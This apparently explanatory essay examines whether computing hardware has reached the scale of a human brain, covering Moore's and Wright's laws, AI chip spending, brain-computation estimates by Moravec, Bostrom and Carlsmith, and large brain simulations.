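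Moore was embarrassed by the term "Moore's law" for years. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes him as saying he grew more relaxed about it once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

Moore's Law was only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. An agreed target can get thousands of engineers to attempt the same thing at the same time, but it can't guarantee that they succeed. Clock speeds stalled after 2005, although every processor maker wanted them to keep rising. Intel also fell behind the two-year schedule in the 2010s, despite having every reason to keep to it.

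The roadmaps also clarify what "regardless of intent" can mean. The people who followed them meant to double the number of transistors each time and worked hard to do it, but they didn't intend the distant result, a machine with the processing power of a brain.

### Wright's law

If sales really drive progress, costs should depend on how much the industry has produced and not simply on the date. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a formula of this kind for aeroplanes:

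cost = a × X^(−b)

Here X is the total number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b describes how quickly costs fall. Each time X doubles, the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Engineers still use the formula, even for products that hardly exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

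Wright's law has no date in it, while Moore's law, in the loose sense, has nothing else. But the two give the same curve if production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, so that X = A × e^(gt), where t is time. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = a × A^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost over time, at the rate b × g. An observer who looked only at the dates would see Moore's law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

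If Wright's law is the real cause, Moore's law holds only as long as output keeps growing. In an industry with a 20% learning rate, costs fall 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If annual output has doubled every year for a long time, cumulative output also doubles every year, so costs fall 20% a year. If sales then stop growing and the industry makes the same number of units each year, cumulative output takes two years to double, then four, then eight, so each 20% fall in costs takes twice as long as the one before.

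Anyone forecasting with Wright's law therefore has to forecast sales first. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to about $300 by 2040, assuming the payload people send up keeps growing by 13.3% a year.

We can also use Wright's law to ask whether falling prices alone could keep the loop going. Suppose prices follow costs, and annual purchases are proportional to price^(−ε), where ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly customers respond to price. The percentage growth rate of cumulative output, X, is then proportional to X^(bε − 1), where b is the exponent in Wright's law. If b × ε equals 1, growth is steadily exponential. If it's less than 1, growth slows as X increases. With a learning rate of 20%, steady exponential growth would require an ε of about 3.1, which means that halving the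 price would have to increase annual purchases more than eightfold.

This crude model suggests that falling prices probably couldn't have sustained exponential growth by themselves, because demand would have had to respond to them very strongly. The industry also needed customers who would have bought more even at a constant price, because the economy was growing or somebody had invented a new use for computers.

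### A test on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws using past cost and production figures they collected for 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years, with costs adjusted for inflation.

They tested each formula by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data before a given year, forecasting the cost in every later year, and measuring the error. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 37,745 errors to analyse. Besides the laws of Moore and Wright, they tested several rivals, including Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on the current year's output (pure economies of scale). They dropped one rival, a formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws, because it fitted past data well but forecast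 badly.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law's were nearly as good. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign that producers learn from experience as well as benefiting from economies of scale.

The forecasting errors were fairly modest. Based on the fitted figures, a typical forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. A threefold error in cost would shift the predicted arrival of brain-scale hardware by about three years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The error for chips could easily be larger, because the averages include goods such as beer and refined sugar, which were among the easiest to forecast.

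The two laws did about equally well because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost all 62 cases, as Sahal's explanation requires. Nagy and colleagues checked the explanation by estimating b directly for each technology and comparing it with the value Sahal's formula implies. The two values agreed closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used a different statistical model on 51 products and also found that the laws performed similarly.

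We can't tell from these tests which law is right. As Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, that would take many cases in which production didn't grow exponentially, and their database had almost none. The difference matters a great deal here because under Wright's law, customers who stop buying more chips also slow the fall in cost, while under Moore's law, Nagy and colleagues write, progress is "inexorable", since it depends on time and not on anything people control.

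### Does demand cause the fall in cost?

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law wouldn't show that sales make products cheaper, because lower prices also increase sales. If costs fell every year for some unrelated reason and customers bought more as a result, cumulative output and cost would follow the same curve.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying US military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them at the front, not because weapons had become cheap. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. If it had grown exponentially, the effect of experience on costs would have been hard to separate from the effect of time. The data included 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost figures for more than 500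 military products.

Ford's M-20 armoured car is one of the paper's clearest examples. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work needed for each car kept falling. Wright's law implies this, because cumulative output keeps rising even when monthly output falls. Across all the products, experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, though the split varied a lot between products. The paper also discusses an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant, which found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

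If the half-and-half split applied to AI chips and growing experience contributed nothing more, performance per dollar would still rise by about 22% a year instead of 49%, and would double every three and a half years instead of every 1.7. But the split may not carry over from armoured cars to chips. The wartime trend included improvements that weapons makers got free from the rest of the economy, whereas the chip industry pays for much of its own research, so a fall in sales might slow its progress more than the split suggests.

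Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a 1994 study of memory chips by Irwin and Klenow, who found that producers learned a lot from the output of other companies, including foreign ones. This supports the idea that the industry can keep going if it loses a company. But experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next in only two of seven cases. Making a lot of the current chip may therefore help less with the next one than Wright's law suggests, except by paying for research.

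Research can also improve a technology before it sells widely. Lafond and colleagues mention work showing that some technologies improved considerably while companies were producing very little. Demand seems to have been a real cause of cheaper chips, but not the only one.

### From video games to AlexNet

Video games are the clearest example of consumer demand producing more powerful computers as a by-product. From the 1990s on, players bought graphics cards that could draw more realistic scenes, and companies such as Nvidia competed to sell them a faster card every year or two. The cards' parallel design, intended for drawing images, also happened to suit neural networks.

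At first, researchers who wanted to use a graphics card for anything besides graphics had to rewrite their problem as an image-drawing task. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of software tools for running ordinary calculations on its cards, hoping to gain scientists and engineers as customers. But the cards were already on sale, and gamers were buying most of them.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of a thousand categories a photograph belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

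Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers for about $500 each. They used two because the network was too big for one card's memory. They wrote in their paper that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger collections of pictures.

Moravec had expected demand for washing machines and sewing machines to have a similar effect. Gamers had already paid for the development of the GTX 580's chip, which no university group could have afforded.

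Only the hardware was a by-product, though. The rest came from researchers who were trying to make machines see. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed the network and wrote the program that trained it, and others had spent years collecting and labelling the photographs.

### AI companies become the main customers

Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales show how much has changed since then. The table adds up those estimates for all the chips Epoch AI tracks, in constant 2025 dollars.

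| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the quarter | $3.8 billion | $22.4 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 2.32 |
| Computing power sold (early 2023 = 1) | 1 | 6 | 40 |

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose about 16-fold and performance per dollar about 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose 40-fold. That is 5.3 doublings, 4.0 from higher spending and 1.3 from better performance per dollar. By this measure, about three quarters of the growth came from buyers spending more.

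However, the shares contributed by spending and by performance per dollar depend heavily on the starting date. In the first of those years, spending on chips rose sixfold, while performance per dollar barely improved. Epoch AI links the surge in spending to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. From early 2024 to late 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so each contributed about half of the growth.

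The early figures are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has data for Nvidia from 2022, for Google from 2023 and for other designers only from 2024. Missing sales in 2023 would make the growth look too fast. Most of the estimates could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. But Nvidia's published accounts show similar growth. Epoch AI puts the company's revenue from AI computing products at $11.3 billion for the year to January 2023, or $2.8 billion a quarter. In the nine months to October 2025, it averaged $37 billion a quarter, 13 times as much.

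Spending also appears to be the larger factor in the growth of the biggest individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a separate dataset, found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. In a year, performance doubled 1.33 times and spending doubled once, so spending again accounts for three quarters of the doublings. The paper also found that private companies had pulled ahead of governments and universities in building these machines.

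This way of dividing up the growth leaves out the effect of sales on the chips themselves. For example, the money that buyers spent on the H100 helped Nvidia pay for later chips. If we could count that effect, spending would account for even more of the growth.

Until the early 2010s, the growth in computing power available to AI was largely a by-product of sales to people who bought chips for other purposes. Now that growth comes mostly from companies that buy chips to build and run capable AI. Since 2024, more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue has come from its data-centre division, which excludes gaming cards.

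Amazon's Trainium2, a chip designed for AI, shows how directly demand can increase chip production. Epoch AI attributes the growth in its production largely to one customer, the AI developer Anthropic. By the end of 2025, two of the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million of these chips. Amazon reported a total of 1.4 million a few weeks later.

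The change isn't complete. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, and a cloud company that rents out computing power may care only about the rent. Ordinary products also still pay for some of the underlying technology. Apple was selling phones with chips from TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, two years before Nvidia released the H100, which uses a version of that process. A company that wants a better AI model also isn't necessarily trying to match a brain.

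Still, the argument that nobody needs to aim at powerful AI describes the years before AlexNet much better than 2025. The old demand came from millions of people with unrelated reasons for buying a computer, so a slump in one market could leave the others intact. Most of the new demand depends on the single expectation that AI will earn back its cost. If buyers stopped expecting this and held their spending steady, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

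### The market de Garis expected

De Garis expected brain building to become a huge business. A page from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University, written in about 1997 while he was working in Japan, gives the forecast that brain-like computers would be a trillion-dollar industry in twenty years. In his February 2001 essay on gods and exterminators, he predicted that the world would spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computing within ten to twenty years.

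That is more than the world economy produces in a year, even now. The essay's deadline was 2021, and in the year to January 2023 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, took in the $11.3 billion mentioned above. Spending on all the chips that Epoch AI tracks came to about $196 billion in 2025, so even $100 trillion would have been some 500 times too high. He was also counting products other than chips, such as household robots and teaching machines, but no plausible estimate for these would make up the difference. His forecast from the 1990s looks much more accurate, since spending on AI chips alone had reached about a fifth of a trillion dollars by 2025.

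De Garis used the later figure to argue that the economic and military pressure to build artificial brains would probably be irresistible. The computing power sold each quarter grew 40-fold on a tiny fraction of the money he predicted, so the growth didn't need a market nearly that large. But the figure can't support his argument about pressure, because the market he predicted never existed.

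## How much computing matches a human brain, and do machines have it?

When machines reach brain scale depends on how much computing matches a brain and how fast computing gets cheaper. Most estimates for the brain fall between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and machines now cover that range. A gaming card reaches about 10^14, a single Nvidia H100 about 10^15, and a hundred H100s about 10^17. But these are peak speeds, and the chips have far less memory than a brain seems to need.

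### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do something like its job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation:

1. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there.
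2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. It therefore does the work of a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue does as much work for its size, the whole brain is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

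The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons (nerve cells) instead of by volume, and got 10^13. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the round numbers in his 1998 book, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, counting neurons would give only 10^12.

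His figure also assumes very efficient software. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating the individual neurons.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. An estimate of 10^16 instructions per second for the brain would fit the match equally well if Kasparov's efficiency were about 1/3,000, so the match is weak evidence for Moravec's figure.

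### Counting signals between neurons

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at connections called synapses. Bostrom multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

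Bostrom's firing rate of 100 spikes per second now looks much too high. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task. If we replace Bostrom's 100 with 1, his formula gives 2.5 × 10^15, which removes most of the gap between his estimate and Moravec's.

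The number of synapses is less of a problem, because Bostrom's 500 trillion is near the middle of the same report's range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. He also considered that his estimate might be too low. If the exact timing of spikes matters, a simulation might have to advance in steps of one millisecond instead of ten, which would multiply the work by ten. He kept the estimate because his other inputs seemed too high.

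### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer the question in its title. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software and enough memory. A shorter companion, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), describes his four methods.

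Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model needs about one operation to represent the effect of each arrival, but he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The model must also compute whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

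Learning and the brain's other signals could add to this. Carlsmith thought learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of its processes are slow. He expected the other signals, such as electric fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little because they are generally slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can do and scales up to the whole, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith objected that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to the lighting, and signals when something it predicted fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether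 we scale up by neurons, volume or something else. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 per second at ten pictures a second. If matching human performance takes 100 times as much, and the task occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, then matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He called his inputs "very made-up".

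The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 with 8-bit numbers. This isn't a strict ceiling, because a brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. But several of the experts were confident that matching a brain takes far less computing than this.

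Finally, the communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication capacity, multiplied it by the typical ratio of arithmetic to communication in supercomputers, and got about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this estimate without checking it.

He personally estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

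Carlsmith found that most other published estimates multiply synapses by firing rates, as Bostrom did, and differ mainly in their inputs. Their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17. These estimates would all be wrong if that method is wrong, so they add less support than their number suggests.

### Why "the brain's FLOP/s" has no single value

A brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so any FLOP/s figure for it is an estimate of equivalent computing power, which depends heavily on what is compared. Moravec noted that people doing general-purpose calculation, as a computer does, manage less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. But a computer would need perhaps 10^14 operations per second to imitate the same brain.

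Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would do the job, but there is no number "equivalent" to the steel bridge until you say what you want to know. He separates several things that people might mean by the brain's FLOP/s:

- The least computing that performs the brain's tasks by any method. A method much better than the brain's might need very little.
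- The computing needed to perform the tasks in a brain-like way. The answer then depends on how brain-like the method has to be.
- The computing needed by a program that people could realistically find, through engineering or training. This could be much more than the least possible.

A fourth option, rating the brain as if it were a computer, either reduces to one of the first two or raises new problems.

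Carlsmith avoided choosing between them by looking for an amount of computing that would be enough, without claiming that it was the minimum. The argument for brain-scale hardware depends only on a sufficient amount. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s has the necessary speed, even if a more efficient program could run on a thousandth of that.

### What could move the estimate?

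The figure would rise sharply if individual neurons turned out to do complicated calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron. Carlsmith noted that running such a network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2015, Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, reached almost the same figure, 1.075 × 10^21, by counting possible computations in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals.

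Neither result shows that a machine needs 10^21. A network that imitates a neuron may be an inefficient description of what the neuron does, just as a film of a clock takes more data than the time it shows. The calculations in the dendrites could also be real but not matter to the brain's performance.

Simulating a brain in finer biological detail takes more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, expected it to need a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. That is well above Carlsmith's best guess, but copying a brain is harder than matching its abilities, and the workshop participants were not a random sample.

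In 2005 Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a collaboration between IBM and the Swiss university EPFL that planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons on a computer with 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He estimated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, though scaling Blue Brain's figures up to his own count of 10^11 neurons gives ten times that.

There are also reasons to expect a lower figure. If many neurons carry the same noisy signal, a program can replace the group with something simpler. Evolution also had to build the brain from cells, keep it small and supplied with energy, and modify it step by step, while an engineer starting from scratch has none of those constraints. Carlsmith found the reasons for going below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more convincing than those for going above it.

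Recent work hasn't settled how much computing matches a human brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, but as a convenient unit, not as the speed at which a computer would reproduce a mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It gets there by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. But 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second is the fastest a neuron could possibly fire. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15, in line with the older estimates. (A second calculation in the paper, from the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.2 × 10^18.)

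Better data about neurons might not be enough to narrow the range. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old, simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns but could not explain how the chip processes information, even though people had designed it. We should therefore be cautious about any claim that these methods have shown which details of a neuron matter.

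### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008. He was right, as IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005. He had also reported IBM's plan to build a machine capable of more than 10^15 by about 2005, but Blue Gene/L reached only about a quarter of that speed.

He expected the record to reach 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 4 × 10^17 in 2020, so he was right again. The record was 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997. It doubled about every 13 months up to Blue Gene/L and about every 17 months from then to Fugaku, both within the 12 to 18 months he assumed. At the later rate, the record would have passed 10^17 in about 2017.

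Fugaku's budget, including the development of its technology, was about $1 billion, ten times Bostrom's yardstick of $100 million. His forecast did just as well by that yardstick. By Carlsmith's figures, Nvidia's V100 chip had a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $10,000. A thousand of them had a combined peak of about 10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $10 million, not counting servers and cables. The chips reached that peak with less precise numbers than the 64-bit ones used for supercomputer rankings, but neural networks don't need the extra precision.

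Moravec made several forecasts and raised his target over time. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would do 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In 2020 the V100 did ten times as much for that price. In 1998 he expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s.

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 in 2025 money. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia lists its peak speed as about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Moravec's prediction about speed therefore came true in the middle of the decade he named.

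The list price understates the cost of a working system, because shops often charged more and the card needs a computer around it. The card also reaches its peak speed only on parallel work, though Moravec could reasonably reply that the brain's work is parallel too.

He was right even though progress slowed. In 1997 a personal computer had a little over 100 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS took about 20 doublings. At the pace he observed then, one doubling a year, computers would have got there in about 2017. They took until about 2025, or roughly 16 months per doubling.

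Moravec's forecast also covered memory, but there he was wrong by a factor of thousands. He put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes. Hard disks can hold 100 million megabytes fairly cheaply, but reading it all would take hours. Moravec's ideal machine would go through its whole memory in about a second.

### What the machines of 2026 could match

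An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, less than a year's pay for most full-time workers in the United States. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is near 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Its peak is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is above the level that Carlsmith thought was more than 90% likely to be enough.

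The price of one H100's computing power has to fall by a factor of 26 to reach $1,000. If performance per dollar keeps rising at the recent rate of 49% a year, that takes ln(26) / ln(1.49), or about eight years. At 20% a year, it takes about eighteen. That rate is close to the 22% that might remain if growing sales stopped making chips cheaper. The table shows the same calculation for the main estimates, counting only the price of the chips.

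| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | H100s needed | Cost in 2025 | Years to $1,000 at 49% | Years to $1,000 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 0.1 | $2,600 | 2 | 5 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 1 | $26,000 | 8 | 18 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure) | 100 | $2.6 million | 20 | 43 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's high mark, Dettmers) | 1,000,000 | $26 billion | 43 | 94 |

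On the newer Blackwell chip, which offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the older chip, 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $11,000. That price would fall to $1,000 in about six years if performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, or in about thirteen years at 20% a year.

The choice of estimate affects who could own such a machine more than whether it exists. If Moravec was right, gamers can already buy one, and it is a by-product in the sense he described. If the brain needs 10^21, only the owners of the largest data centres have enough, and they spent tens of billions of dollars to run AI. A machine with a brain's speed then wouldn't become a consumer product until the late 2060s, even if chips kept improving at the recent rate.

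### Speed without memory

In 1998 Moravec and Bostrom could treat memory as secondary because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain. The ratio is now far lower on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory for its 10^15 FLOP/s, or less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second.

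At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, which cost about $33 million. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes, which would fill 12,500. A designer could save money by adding slower, cheaper memory, but the processors would then spend more of their time waiting for data.

The lower firing rates in recent work make this mismatch worse. If neurons fire once a second instead of a hundred times, a computer has a hundredth as many signals to process, but it still has to store every synapse.

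Current AI models also have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. Parameters are the adjustable numbers set during a model's training, and they roughly correspond to the strengths of synapses. Most leading developers keep their models' sizes secret, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many parameters it takes to do the work of a synapse, or whether a machine needs to match the brain's number.

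### Networks the size of a brain

Several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations show how much of a machine's peak speed remains when it has to move signals around a network like the brain's.

In one early run, IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time, so one second of brain activity took about six and a half minutes to simulate. Japan's K computer simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the head that contains most of the brain's neurons but has a simple, repetitive structure.

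*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics chips. The model ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second.

We can compare that run with the simple method of counting signals. At 7 spikes per second, 47.8 trillion synapses pass on about 3.3 × 10^14 signals per simulated second. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so each graphics chip handled about 370 million signals a second. Such chips can do trillions of operations a second, so arithmetic clearly did not limit the simulation's speed.

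Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, described a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the part of LineShine it used (about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s).

Two features of the brain cause much of the loss. Each neuron connects to thousands of others scattered across the network, so the computer keeps fetching small pieces of data from unrelated places in its memory. The processors also have to send one another huge numbers of messages, which averaged 357 bytes, while the links between processors work best with messages of several thousand bytes.

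The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes (its separate computers) to fit in memory. Together, those nodes have about 2.7 × 10^15 bytes of memory, 27 times what Moravec allowed for a brain. Feng and colleagues don't say how much slower than real time the simulation ran.

To save memory, the program can generate its synapses from a formula instead of storing them. The formula produces random-looking numbers, and when a neuron fires, the program runs it again to get the same synapses back. Eugene Izhikevich used a similar trick in an earlier brain simulation because he lacked the memory to store 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths. But the trick works only if the synapses never change. A brain holds most of what it knows in the strengths of its synapses, and no short formula can regenerate the strengths that learning produces.

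Two other supercomputers are often mentioned, but no one has published a simulation of a whole human brain on either. Fugaku simulated the cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons were much more detailed, and it sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to 86 billion neurons gives about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or more if the simulation ran slower than real time. If a machine needed that much detail to match what a brain can do, the requirement could be far above 10^17 FLOP/s.

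The other is JUPITER, in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. They estimated from this that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had demonstrated a network on JUPITER with as many neurons and connections as the human cerebral cortex, but the paper gives only an estimate for that machine. In a separate test, a model of part of a monkey's visual system, with only 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 chips.

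These slow speeds show that a machine with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s couldn't run a network like these in real time. They don't refute Carlsmith's 10^15, because he assumed that memory and communication wouldn't slow the machine down, and he was asking about the brain's tasks, which a program might perform without simulating any neurons.

The networks also leave out most of what makes a brain useful. In the LineShine model, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model uses brain scans to set how strongly regions connect, but it connects individual neurons at random. It can't learn, because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to set realistic rules for changing synapses across the whole brain. They used it to compare patterns of firing in a normal and an epileptic brain, not to perform any task.

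More computing power wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, few enough for a laptop to simulate, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

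## Can chips keep improving?

The price forecasts above assume that performance per dollar will keep rising by 20% to 49% a year, in some cases for decades. Conventional chips could probably become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which at the recent pace would take until the early 2040s. But transistors now shrink far more slowly than before, and memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic performance.

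### Earlier predictions of the end

Engineers began predicting the end of this growth in the mid-1970s, when the integrated circuit was about fifteen years old. Moravec described this as the first of two waves of warnings. The finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely longer than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and experienced engineers wrote articles explaining why chips couldn't shrink much further. They argued that each component contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation would soon ruin most components. They also warned that stronger electric fields made atoms creep through the crystal, and that chips would soon produce more heat than anyone could remove.

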